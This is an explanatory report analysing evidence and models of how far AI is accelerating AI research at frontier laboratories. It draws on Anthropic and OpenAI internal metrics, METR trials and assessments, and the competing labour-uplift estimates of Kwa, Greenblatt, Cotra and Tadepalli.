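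An agent can have a clear score to improve and still lack an idea for improving it. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which agents try to invent a machine-learning method as good as one from a recent paper they have never seen. That method teaches a model from its own earlier mistakes. The best agents achieved only 15% of the method's gain, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of GPU time. These are early results for a single method, but they suggest that compute and a clear score were not enough.

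Learning in one field may also fail to transfer to others. One supplier told Barber and Denain that maths tasks are easy to create but do less to improve a model's other abilities. If such poor transfer is common, AI would probably get much better at AI research while improving slowly in biology or business. A shortage of data that is slow and expensive to collect would then limit what an explosion could do for the rest of the world more than the explosion itself.

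### What a three-month run does to a year

Chan and colleagues consider training runs the most important process in AI research that takes time however much labour is available. Suppose each generation of AI needs a three-month run and is twice as good as the last. A laboratory that starts each run the day the previous one ends gets four generations a year, so its AI is 16 times better after a year. If testing adds a month to each cycle, the laboratory gets three generations and its AI is eight times better.

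More researchers could make each generation better, but they couldn't fit a fifth into the year. For four generations to reach the 500-fold improvement from the 17-month calculation within one year, each would have to be almost five times better than the last.

Training several models at once doesn't remove the limit. If the laboratory divided its chips into three groups and started a run every month, it could release a model every month, each trained with a third of the compute. But a model that finished training at the end of March could only help design runs that started in April or later, and the first of those would end in June. There would still be only four generations of AI researchers a year, and Ord's minimum generation time would limit the growth rate in the same way.

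### Why runs stop getting longer

Developers could choose a training time other than three months. In a 2025 analysis of 38 leading language models, Epoch AI found that training runs had been getting about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020. It expected this growth to stop around 2027, when runs would reach about nine months. The reason comes from *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022), which argued that a run started later with better chips and algorithms will outperform a very long one. That paper put the limit at 14 to 15 months.

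A simple version of the argument reproduces Epoch AI's newer figure. Suppose a laboratory wants the best possible model by a certain date, and starts training d years before it. The run's compute is proportional to d, but the laboratory is stuck with the chips and algorithms it had at the start. If these improve at a combined rate g, the effective compute of the run is proportional to:

d · e^(−g·d)

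The longest worthwhile training run lasts 1/g years, where g is the combined continuous growth rate of algorithmic efficiency and compute per dollar. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year and that chips give 1.35 times as much compute per dollar each year. That makes g equal to ln 3 + ln 1.35, or about 1.40, so the limit is about 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Increases in run length have contributed about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. When runs stop getting longer, that growth will slow unless developers add chips faster.

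The same formula would apply during an explosion. On a fixed set of chips, only the algorithms improve, so the longest worthwhile training run is about 1.44 times the doubling time of software efficiency. At today's doubling time of 4.5 months, that is about six and a half months. If efficiency doubled every month, it would be about six weeks, and a laboratory that still trained for three months would finish with algorithms one-eighth as efficient as the newest ones.

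### Ways to shorten the wait

Halving the length of a training run on the same chips halves the compute, but better algorithms can make up for the loss. Eth and Davidson, writing for Forethought, give the example of a two-month run and a 30-fold gain in training efficiency. A laboratory could use a factor of three to cut the run to 20 days and the remaining factor of ten to train a better model. If it kept dividing its gains this way, runs would keep getting shorter, but each generation would improve less than if the whole gain went into a better model.

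A laboratory can also finish a training run sooner by using more of its chips. By the rough calculation earlier, a fleet like OpenAI's at the end of 2025 could perform 10^26 operations in about three days, so a three-month run of that size would use only about a thirtieth of the fleet. Part of the apparent time limit is therefore a compute limit, because the extra chips would have to come from experiments or customers. But each training step has to wait for the one before, so even an unlimited number of chips couldn't make a run instantaneous.

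Another option is to keep improving the same pre-trained model with reinforcement learning, better tools or better instructions. Eth and Davidson cite an analysis in which a single improvement of this kind often helped a model in particular domains as much as five times the training compute would. OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025, most of which came without much better pre-training, suggests that such improvements can continue for years, though it doesn't show that they could continue at ten times the speed.

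*Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch*, a rough research note that Forethought published in 2025, estimates the delay if laboratories have to train each new model from scratch. If the first training run lasts 100 days, an explosion takes about three times as long as it would without retraining and, except under very extreme assumptions, more than ten months in total. If the first run lasts 30 days, it takes about twice as long, and more than seven months. In this model, training time slows an explosion but does not prevent it. This result depends on runs continuing to get shorter, which nobody has tested at the frontier.

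An AI agent has made this trade-off on a small scale. *AutoSFT* (2026) gave an agent ten hours to find good training data for a model. The agent used more data in each of the first four rounds, up to 264,000 examples, then cut back to 69,000 by the end. Once it had a good model, it gained more from another quick attempt than from a longer run.

Reinforcement learning, however, may make training time a tighter limit as tasks get longer. Suppose a model needs 200 rounds of practice and must finish all its attempts in one round before starting the next. The practice takes about a day and a half if each attempt takes ten minutes, but more than six months if each takes a full day. More chips would allow more attempts in each round but wouldn't shorten a day-long attempt. Developers can overlap some rounds or run the model faster, but one of the suppliers Barber and Denain interviewed expects the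 field to move towards long tasks, and a model meant to do months of research by itself may need to practise on them.

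## From faster coding to faster research

None of these limits concerns writing code, which AI has sped up more quickly than any other part of AI research. The effect of faster coding on the pace of research depends on how much of the work was coding to begin with and on what researchers do with the time they save.

### When coding is half the work

Take a researcher who spends ten hours on each project. Five go on code and five on everything else, such as choosing what to test, reading the results and talking to colleagues. If AI makes the coding twice as fast, a project takes seven and a half hours, and the researcher finishes a third more of them. If coding takes no time at all, a project takes five hours and output doubles. It can't do more than double, because the other five hours haven't changed. Amdahl's law gives the general rule:

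speed-up = 1 / ((1 − c) + c/g)

Here c is the share of time spent on coding before AI, and g is the coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up coding. If c is 0.5, a tenfold coding uplift multiplies output by 1.8, and a hundredfold uplift multiplies it by 1.98. However large g gets, the multiplier can't exceed 1.25 if c is 0.2, or 5 if c is 0.8.

Coding itself includes slow steps, such as review. Suppose a team used to spend four hours writing code for every hour it spent reviewing it. If AI writes eight times as much code and people review it as carefully as before, review alone takes eight hours, up from five for writing and review combined. Human review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic, which now has Claude review proposed changes too. In a test on past code, this Claude reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the claude.ai website.

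Amdahl's law assumes that every project keeps needing the same mix of code and other work, but researchers can change the mix. Suppose three of the five non-coding hours in a ten-hour project go on working out which of several designs is most likely to succeed. If coding takes no time, the researcher can instead build all of them and compare the results in one hour. The project then takes three hours instead of ten, so output rises 3.3-fold. The gain beyond a doubling comes from testing every design instead of working out which one to build. But each project needs several test runs instead of one, and there are more projects, so a laboratory short of experiment compute couldn't let everyone work this way.

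In July 2026, Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, used a formula that covers both cases:

U = (c · g^(σ−1) + 1 − c)^(1/(σ−1))

U is the labour uplift, meaning how many times faster researchers would have to do everything to get as much done without AI. In this formula, σ measures how easily code can replace a researcher's other work, not how easily labour can replace compute. At σ = 0 the formula turns into Amdahl's law. With c at 0.5, it gives these labour uplifts:

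| σ | Coding 2× faster | Coding 10× faster | Coding 100× faster | Coding takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Amdahl's law) | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 4 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 3.2 | 10 | no ceiling |
| 2 | 1.5 | 5.5 | 51 | no ceiling |

### What Anthropic has counted

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. That figure counts only lines that Anthropic could trace to Claude. The tracing misses some of Claude's lines, and other automatic tools wrote some of the rest, so people typed fewer than one line in five. In an October 2026 securities filing, Anthropic put Claude's share of code contributions in September at over 90%.

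The share of code that AI writes is a poor guide to productivity. An engineer who used to write 100 lines a day and now adds 900 lines from Claude has an AI share of 90%, but is ten times as productive only if the new lines are worth as much as the old ones. Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on AI safety, guessed in a post that engineers with a 90% share would get less than twice as much done, because AI lets people produce a lot of low-value code with little effort.

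Anthropic's engineers merged 2.5 times as many lines of code a day in the last quarter of 2025 as in 2021–2024, 5.8 times as many in the first quarter of 2026, and eight times as many in the second. According to the October filing, daily code per engineer in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level. The ratio therefore rose by about 40% in the second quarter and more than fivefold in the third. Part of the jump may be due to a difference in what Anthropic counted, since the filing describes code contributed rather than code merged.

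Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Some of the new code does jobs that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. Anthropic would presumably never have paid someone to spend four years on those fixes, so they were worth less than four years of an engineer's time.

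Anthropic also estimates that Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated the AI's role on a scale proposed by Epoch AI, from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but none of it was fully autonomous.

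Anthropic's own models produced the ratings, based on work that had left a written record. The index also measures who does the work rather than how much faster it gets done. If the 26% took no human time and nothing else changed, Amdahl's law would limit the labour uplift to 1.35. The true figure could be much higher because AI also helps with most of the remaining work, but the index doesn't measure how much time that help saves.

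### The view from OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) measures how long agents work instead of how much code they write. In mid-August, the company's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Before June, agents worked fewer total hours than people did. An hour of agent work may not be worth an hour of human work, especially when someone runs four or more agents at once and discards much of what they produce.

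A separate AI classifier judged whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, excluding tasks whose outcome was unclear. From January to July, success rates rose at most levels of difficulty. But people had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Agents used very few of their tokens on high-level planning and a large and growing number on code for research and infrastructure.

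The clearest time saving may be in troubleshooting. Researchers now post fewer questions in one of OpenAI's main internal help channels, and one team stopped holding office hours because so few people came. Estimates that assume AI helps only with code would miss this saving, because waiting for a colleague to fix a broken experiment is not strictly coding time.

Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that by November, OpenAI's agents were completing 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs trained models. Those failures will matter more as agents take over the rest of the work.

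OpenAI also reports that each active experimenter ran more experiments in August than in any month since tracking began in January 2025. The number of experiments is a closer measure of research output than lines of code, but OpenAI's compute grew a lot over the same period. Researchers with more chips would have run more experiments even without better agents, and the published data don't separate the two effects.

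In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and within a week the number of chips assigned to reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59%. About 85% of the freed capacity went to other models. So researchers had other work ready for the chips, though it may have been less valuable than the work it replaced.

The agents use a lot of compute themselves. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, measures this use at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Udinmwen reports that by November some researchers were using as much as $23,000 worth a day at those prices, enough to rent about 320 H100s around the clock at $3 an hour each. By the earlier estimate, OpenAI had roughly 200 chips per human researcher for all of its training and experiments. The comparison exaggerates the burden, because customer prices include a profit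 and the median researcher used only about $600 worth a day in August. But if use keeps doubling every month, coding agents will soon compete with experiments for chips.

### Kwa's inference from eight times the code

Under Amdahl's law, code output could not have risen eightfold. If coding was half the work and every project still needs the same amount of code, twice as many projects means twice as much code and no more. So if the new lines are comparable to the old ones, Anthropic's researchers must have moved towards work that uses more code. Kwa uses this to estimate their labour uplift without knowing how much faster they code. If M is the increase in code output, and researchers divide their time so as to get the most research done, then:

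M = g^σ / U^(σ−1)

For M = 8, U is about 2.8 and barely depends on σ. If code is a poor replacement for other work, researchers spend little time coding, so they must be coding extremely fast to produce eight times as much, and most of their day is free for other work. If code is a good replacement, they spend most of the day coding, and a modest coding uplift explains the eightfold increase. The last two columns of the table apply the same formula to the third-quarter figure of 45.

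| σ | Coding uplift, 8× the code | Time spent coding | Labour uplift | Coding uplift, 45× the code | Labour uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 | 550 | 3.7 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 | 45 | 6.7 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 | 23 | 12.2 |

The values in the first labour column agree closely by coincidence, because the effect of σ nearly cancels when M is close to e² (about 7.4), and here M is 8. When M is 45, the estimate is much less precise, and the labour uplift could be anywhere from 3.7 to 12.2. A 550-fold coding uplift is hard to believe, which makes the lowest value unlikely if the lines of code are comparable. But a 45-fold increase in code also makes it harder to believe that the lines are comparable.

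Kwa's result depends more on c, the share of time researchers spent coding before AI, than on σ. He set c at 0.5, roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable, and he admits to substantial uncertainty about it. At σ = 1 the labour uplift is 8^c, which is 4.3 if coding took 70% of researchers' time but only 1.9 if it took 30%. Output more than doubled only if they used to spend over a third of their time coding.

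The estimated labour uplift also depends on how valuable the new code is. When Kwa assumed that AI speeds up low-stakes code much more than high-stakes code, the uplift fell to between 2.3 and 2.7. He also estimated the effect of verbose code. In METR's trial of early 2025, ten developers added 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is longer than necessary by a factor of 1.83, the middle of that range, the uplift falls to about 2. Kwa doubts that verbosity explains much of the recent increase, because AI already wrote most of the code when output was 2.5 times the old level.

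People may also write code that hardly helps. Kwa gives examples from METR, such as redoing a project's entire statistical method for one check. His formula assumes that researchers divide their time rationally, so the extra code counts as evidence that it was worth writing. But someone who thinks code is a poor substitute for judgement could take the same increase as evidence that researchers now write too much code, perhaps because writing it has become easy and fun. If the new code is 1.5 times as long as it needs to be and half of it has no research value, the eightfold increase shrinks to 2.7-fold and the labour uplift falls to about 1.6.

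Kwa's own central estimate is 2.5 for coding agents alone, and some of his colleagues at METR disagree. The estimate might be too low in one respect, because it assumes that AI helps only with code. If AI also made the other half of the work 1.3 times as fast, 2.8 would become 3.2.

### Greenblatt's objections to the fourfold gain

Researchers' own estimates are higher. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees on its research teams about Claude Mythos Preview. The median respondent reported producing about four times as much with it as they would have without AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic thought the true increase was somewhat lower but found the claim plausible.

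Ryan Greenblatt thought it very unlikely. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, published that April, he complained that Anthropic had released almost nothing about the survey and hadn't explained what it meant by productivity. He distinguishes several meanings:

- AI is worth as much as having every employee work four times faster at everything, which he calls serial labour acceleration.
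- AI is worth as much as having four times as many employees. This is a much weaker claim, because large groups duplicate work and have to coordinate.
- Last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI. This is weaker too, because people choose different work when they have AI.

Greenblatt's low-confidence guess for the first was 1.55, or about 1.75 for research engineering alone. He believed that well-informed Anthropic employees would put it closer to 1.5 than to 4. If he came to believe the gain was really fourfold, he would shorten his median forecast for a fully automated coder from about four years to 1.3 years.

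He also estimated how a labour uplift would affect overall progress, guessing that algorithmic progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. That is close to a σ of 1 between labour and compute, which he considers reasonable for increases of less than about 30-fold. He then assumes that algorithms account for two thirds of AI progress and that larger training runs, which AI labour doesn't speed up, account for the rest. On these assumptions, a fourfold labour uplift would make algorithms improve about 2.15 times as fast, and AI as a whole about 1.75 times as fast.

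The same rule translates the other estimates:

| Estimate for Anthropic | Labour uplift | Progress in algorithms | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's guess, April 2026 | 1.55 | 1.3× | 1.2× |
| Kwa's formula, 8 times the code | 2.8 | 1.8× | 1.5× |
| Staff survey, March 2026 | 4 | 2.1× | 1.8× |
| Kwa's formula, 45 times the code | 6.7 | 2.8× | 2.2× |

Even taken at face value, a 45-fold increase in code output becomes a 2.2-fold increase in the pace of progress. The exponent is a guess, and Greenblatt considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible for labour. Over that range, a fourfold labour uplift would make overall progress 1.3 to 2.1 times as fast.

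In April, Anthropic held that AI had not come close to doubling its overall pace of progress, and that doubling it would take roughly a 40-fold uplift, about ten times what it had observed. By Greenblatt's rule, a 5.3-fold labour uplift would double the pace, and a 40-fold uplift would make progress more than five times as fast. He suspected that either Anthropic had an unpublished model very different from the public ones, or its survey measured a general impression rather than labour uplift in any strict sense.

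### Controlled trials

A trial that randomly assigns tasks to be done with or without AI avoids most of these problems. METR ran one with experienced open-source developers from February to June 2025. AI made their tasks take 19% longer, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%, although the developers believed it had made them about 20% faster. This result is the best reason to distrust surveys like Anthropic's. But the developers knew their code very well, many had little experience with AI tools, and those tools are now well over a year out of date.

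METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Developers described each task before learning whether they could use AI for it. In a February update, METR (2026) reported that AI cut task time by 18% for the ten developers returning from the first trial, with an interval from 38% less time to 9% more. For the 47 new developers, the cut was 4%, with an interval from 15% less time to 9% more.

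METR considers these results unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Of those who took part, between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20.

For example, suppose a developer has ten tasks. Eight take five hours each by hand, and AI shortens them by 5%. The other two take 20 hours each by hand and two hours each with AI. AI cuts the total from 80 hours to 42, or by 47.5%. If the developer keeps the two long tasks out of the trial, the measured saving is 5%.

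METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably drove away more people. Developers who ran several agents at once had trouble reporting how long each task took, and one completed none of the tasks where AI was not allowed. METR concluded that AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but that the trial was only very weak evidence of how much.

METR also found in March 2026 that project maintainers would not merge many of the AI solutions that pass SWE-bench, a benchmark that uses a program's own tests to check whether a bug is gone. Code can pass every test and still be hard to read or build on, so success rates based on tests overstate how much finished work agents do. The newest models may have narrowed this gap. Anthropic's staff largely thought Claude's code was worse than their own in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026.

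In a survey published in May 2026, METR (2026) asked separately how much AI had increased people's speed and how much it had increased the value of what they produced. The two can differ because a developer can finish a task ten times faster when the task was hardly worth doing. METR describes surveys as useful but flawed, since people struggle to answer complicated questions about quantities. Nobody has run a controlled trial inside a frontier laboratory, where staff have better models and more practice with them.

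### The sceptics and the replies to them

Outside the laboratories, more code has not led to a matching increase in finished products. *Where is the acceleration of science? (2026)* cites work by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI increases lines of code more than tenfold but increases software releases far less. It also notes that economists haven't started publishing dramatically more papers. General software development and economics differ from AI research, but they show how a large gain at one stage of work can shrink by the end.

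In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert (2026) expects the same in AI research. He agrees that coding agents are transforming the work, and in March he predicted a year or more of rapid progress. But he thinks the trend will look more linear than exponential in hindsight, because each round of self-improvement loses something to friction, and adding agents and compute brings more repetition.

Lambert's main example is that agents can automate only narrow tasks. An agent can lower a model's error on one test, but that doesn't always make the model more useful to people. He estimates that over 90% of the difficulty of post-training lies in the last 1–3% of performance, which developers have to gain without making the model worse at other things. He thinks the best researchers are good at making many ideas work together. PostTrainBench can't show whether he is right, because its agents train each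 model for a single test. OpenAI's data fit his view in one respect, since agents do very little of the high-level planning.

Anthropic replies to this kind of objection by arguing that breakthroughs are rare and most progress is incremental. Researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and Claude is now good at most of that. Even if Claude never learned to set good research directions, people could concentrate on that, and each would direct far more work than before. This answers the worry that agents lack vision better than it answers Lambert's point about combining many changes without side effects, which is itself incremental work. Anthropic also leaves a large role for compute. It attributes large-scale progress mostly to tools and resources, because these determine how many experiments a laboratory can run and how quickly. Its staff also produce far more new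 ideas than the company can pursue.

Todd judged in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress much. The most direct reply to this is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimates that the capabilities of Anthropic's models have recently been improving about twice as fast as before.

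In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works backwards from that estimate to the labour uplift it implies. If AI caused the doubling, algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast, because larger training runs account for part of overall progress. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, the labour uplift must be the square of that, or four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so sustaining it takes still more labour. Allowing for this, Cotra arrives at an uplift of roughly tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report one of about twelvefold.

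Cotra's tenfold estimate is within the range that Kwa's formula gives for 45 times as much code, and far above Greenblatt's guess from April. Better models since then could explain part of the difference. But the calculation assumes that AI labour caused the doubling. If more compute or a few unusually good ideas caused most of it, the calculated uplift would be much smaller.

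## The measured speed-up at Anthropic and the dispute over its cause

METR's estimate that Anthropic's models now improve about twice as fast as before is the closest anyone has come to directly measuring how AI affects the pace of AI research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's investigation ran from August 12 to October 29, 2026, with a team equivalent to roughly 2.5 full-time staff. The team held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but accepted free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse the data.

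METR chose its own methods and reached its own conclusions, but Anthropic could turn down individual requests and redact anything that wasn't public. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models itself. It did learn the date each model became available to most of Anthropic's employees. Outsiders see only the models a company releases, but an unreleased model can still help build the next one.

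### A steeper trend since October 2025

The main public evidence of a speed-up comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval is too narrow because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Such an index also depends on an assumption about how the difficulty of its tasks is distributed. When METR varied its assumptions, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would leave almost no acceleration to explain, to 2.9. Brinsa reports that most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

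The ratio also fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. If the earlier scores were too low, part of the measured acceleration never happened, and a true pace 36% higher than those scores suggest for the period before October 2025 would account for the whole drop. If the difference is in benchmark tuning, the ratio for Anthropic alone is the better guide.

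The unreleased models make a lasting change more plausible than a single jump. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), Mowshowitz (2026) says that someone who looked only at public models could argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a one-time leap and that progress otherwise continued as before. He thinks the unreleased models rule this out, and they raised an earlier estimate of about 1.7 to 1.9.

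Most of the METR team settled on a speed-up of about two times for well-specified tasks, partly because of evidence that METR couldn't publish. The team said that 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. They hadn't expected a large speed-up, and Ryan Greenblatt had predicted only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, so wishful thinking probably doesn't explain the estimate.

### What METR said about the cause

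METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration, but calls the figure substantially uncertain. It thinks other factors played a large part in late 2025, when the pace first picked up. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share.

The interviews show how AI could have had such an effect. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more. Research labour had been the binding constraint on those experiments, since the chips could have run them if someone had written the code. Another researcher said that people are now limited only by ideas and compute, and no longer by code. But a third said that hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up.

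METR was confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, as *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also reports. It also saw no significant bottleneck in experiment compute over the next twelve months, according to *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (Barlark, 2026), an article about the debate written by an AI system.

Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't tell why METR expects none. Perhaps better judgement will let researchers learn more from each experiment. Or perhaps Anthropic will buy enough chips to avoid a bottleneck, in which case a laboratory with a fixed supply could still face one. Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing about fourfold a year, which makes the second explanation plausible.

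METR writes that Anthropic removed most of the evidence it had found most informative, and that some of the redactions are hard to describe without revealing what they cover. The missing material also includes forecasts for future models and the reasons behind the 80% figure. METR acknowledges that readers therefore have to rely on its judgement more than they should. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other laboratories go faster.

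### From a doubled pace back to the researchers

Cotra's inference, which the last section introduced, runs from METR's result back to the labour uplift. It starts from the definition of effective compute as training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. On a logarithmic scale the two growth rates add up. Suppose that algorithms used to supply two thirds of the growth, and training compute one third. If overall progress doubles while training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve s times as fast:

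2 = 1/3 + (2/3) · s, so s = 2.5

If algorithms previously supplied only half of the growth, s is 3. Cotra widens the range to between 2 and 3 because both the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it are uncertain.

If labour and experiment compute matter equally, the pace of algorithmic progress is proportional to labour^0.5 × compute^0.5. Multiplying that pace by s without extra compute then takes s² times as much labour, which is 4 to 9 times as much for an s of 2 to 3. Greenblatt at Redwood Research proposed exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute, with which an s of 2.5 takes 5.3 times as much labour.

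Cotra uses this uplift to mean what Greenblatt calls serial labour acceleration, and thinks Anthropic probably couldn't have achieved a tenfold uplift however many people it hired.

The required labour uplift depends heavily on which of METR's figures is used. If overall progress is 1.4 times as fast and AI caused 80% of the increase, algorithms need to improve about 1.5 times as fast and the labour uplift has to be only 2.0, which is less than Kwa's central estimate from July. If overall progress is 2.9 times as fast, the uplift has to be 8.7.

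Cotra estimates a required uplift of about ten after allowing for easy ideas running out, but this allowance may be too small, since a simple version of the growth law gives a larger one. Suppose research effort, with equal weights on labour and experiment compute, used to grow threefold a year, just enough to keep algorithms improving at a steady rate. To sustain 2.5 times that rate for six months, effort has to grow about fourfold in that time instead of 1.7-fold. If AI labour supplies the whole difference, the required uplift rises from about 6 to more than 30. A tenfold uplift would sustain the faster rate for less than two months.

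So either AI became the main driver of the speed-up only recently, or something else caused part of it. METR's view of late 2025 allows for the first explanation. Other causes could include more compute for experiments.

There is a little controlled evidence about the uplift itself. In METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight working hours to speed up a script for fine-tuning (further training that adapts a finished model to some purpose). METR randomly assigned each participant to use either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

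Random assignment avoids the trouble with surveys, and because everyone did the same task, nobody could choose work that suited their tools. By Greenblatt's formula, replacing Opus 4.6 with Fable 5 would make algorithms improve 1.4 times as fast if the result held for all research work. But the task is almost pure programming with a clear score, the kind of work AI helps with most. The trial also doesn't show how much Opus 4.6 helps compared with no AI.

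### Why the doubling doesn't reveal the ceiling

Cotra warns in the subtitle of her essay that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. That would require further labour to keep producing faster progress, and METR's measurement can't show that it will.

In the production function from the earlier section, with equal weights for labour and compute, making algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast takes about six times the labour if σ is 1 and about 11 times if σ is 0.71. Anthropic's staff put their own uplift at about 12, but they did so through emoji reactions in an informal Slack poll, which is too imprecise to distinguish between six and 11.

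To make algorithms improve five times as fast as they used to, a laboratory would need 25 times its original labour if σ is 1, but more than 1,700 times if σ is 0.71. A laboratory that has doubled its rate of progress could therefore expect a second doubling to be as easy and find it almost impossible.

### Tadepalli's reply: more ideas need more chips

Cotra's calculation keeps experiment compute on its old growth path. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a sensible laboratory would increase it faster. If researchers can test ideas faster, each additional chip becomes more useful to them, so the laboratory has a reason to give them more chips.

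Tadepalli uses Greenblatt's formula, with R&D compute as the second input. Suppose AI multiplies research labour by K. The laboratory goes on buying compute until the last chip adds only as much value as it costs. With this formula, the value of the last chip depends on the ratio of labour to compute. If K times the labour leaves the price of compute unchanged, the laboratory restores the old ratio by buying K times the compute. Progress then speeds up by:

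K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K

On a logarithmic scale, AI labour contributes 55% of the gain and the added compute 45%. METR's 80% should then cover both, so AI labour accounts for 44% of the whole acceleration (0.55 × 80%) and R&D compute for 36%, leaving 20% for other causes. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but what it could publish does not rule out faster growth in R&D compute.

A doubling also implies a smaller labour uplift if R&D compute rises along with labour. Algorithms can then improve 2.5 times as fast with 2.5 times the labour, rather than 5.3 times the labour.

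Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an effect of AI. If Anthropic bought more chips only because AI made them more useful, then without AI it would have had neither the extra labour nor the extra chips, so both count as effects of AI. According to Barlark, Tadepalli allows that METR may have counted this way. But anyone who wants to know what AI could do without more chips has to separate the effect of the extra labour from that of the extra chips.

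### The price of extra compute

The even split depends on the laboratory being able to buy more compute at the same price. That is probably false, because the chips have to come from a tight market or from customers and training runs. If the price of R&D compute rises by a factor P each time the laboratory doubles the amount it uses, the best response to K times the labour is K^x times the compute, where:

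x = 0.55 / (0.55 + log₂ P)

If the price doesn't change, x is 1. As the price climbs more steeply, x approaches zero. The table applies this to a doubling of overall progress, assuming AI labour and R&D compute together account for all of it.

| Price of R&D compute | Labour uplift | R&D compute against its old trend | AI labour's share of the gain | Overall pace without the extra R&D compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
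| Stays the same | 2.5× | 2.5× | 55% | 1.4× |
| Rises 1.5-fold per doubling | 3.3× | 1.8× | 72% | 1.6× |
| Rises 2.5-fold per doubling | 3.8× | 1.5× | 81% | 1.7× |
| Too high to buy any | 5.3× | 1× | 100% | 2.0× |

According to Barlark's summary of Tadepalli's post, AI labour reaches an 80% share only if the price rises about 2.5-fold with every doubling, which the formula confirms. Even this doesn't reproduce METR's number, because METR left a fifth of the acceleration for other causes, and 81% of the remaining four-fifths is 65% of the whole.

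If labour and compute are complements, compute accounts for more of the speed-up. The laboratory then wants extra chips even at a steep price, because its new labour is worth little without them. According to Barlark, Tadepalli finds that in this case AI labour's share of the speed-up stays under 75% even if the price of compute quadruples with every doubling of its quantity.

The result is the opposite if the research budget is fixed. With exponents of 0.55 and 0.45, a laboratory that can't enlarge its budget should spend 45% of it on compute however productive its researchers become. It would buy no extra compute, so the whole speed-up would be attributed to AI labour. Tadepalli's reply therefore holds only if the laboratory can raise more money when its research becomes more productive. Anthropic fits that description. Todd estimates that its revenue grows about tenfold a year, against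 three- to fourfold for OpenAI, and notes that more revenue means more money for compute. But Anthropic would have spent that money on more chips even if AI hadn't helped its researchers.

### The speed of reallocation

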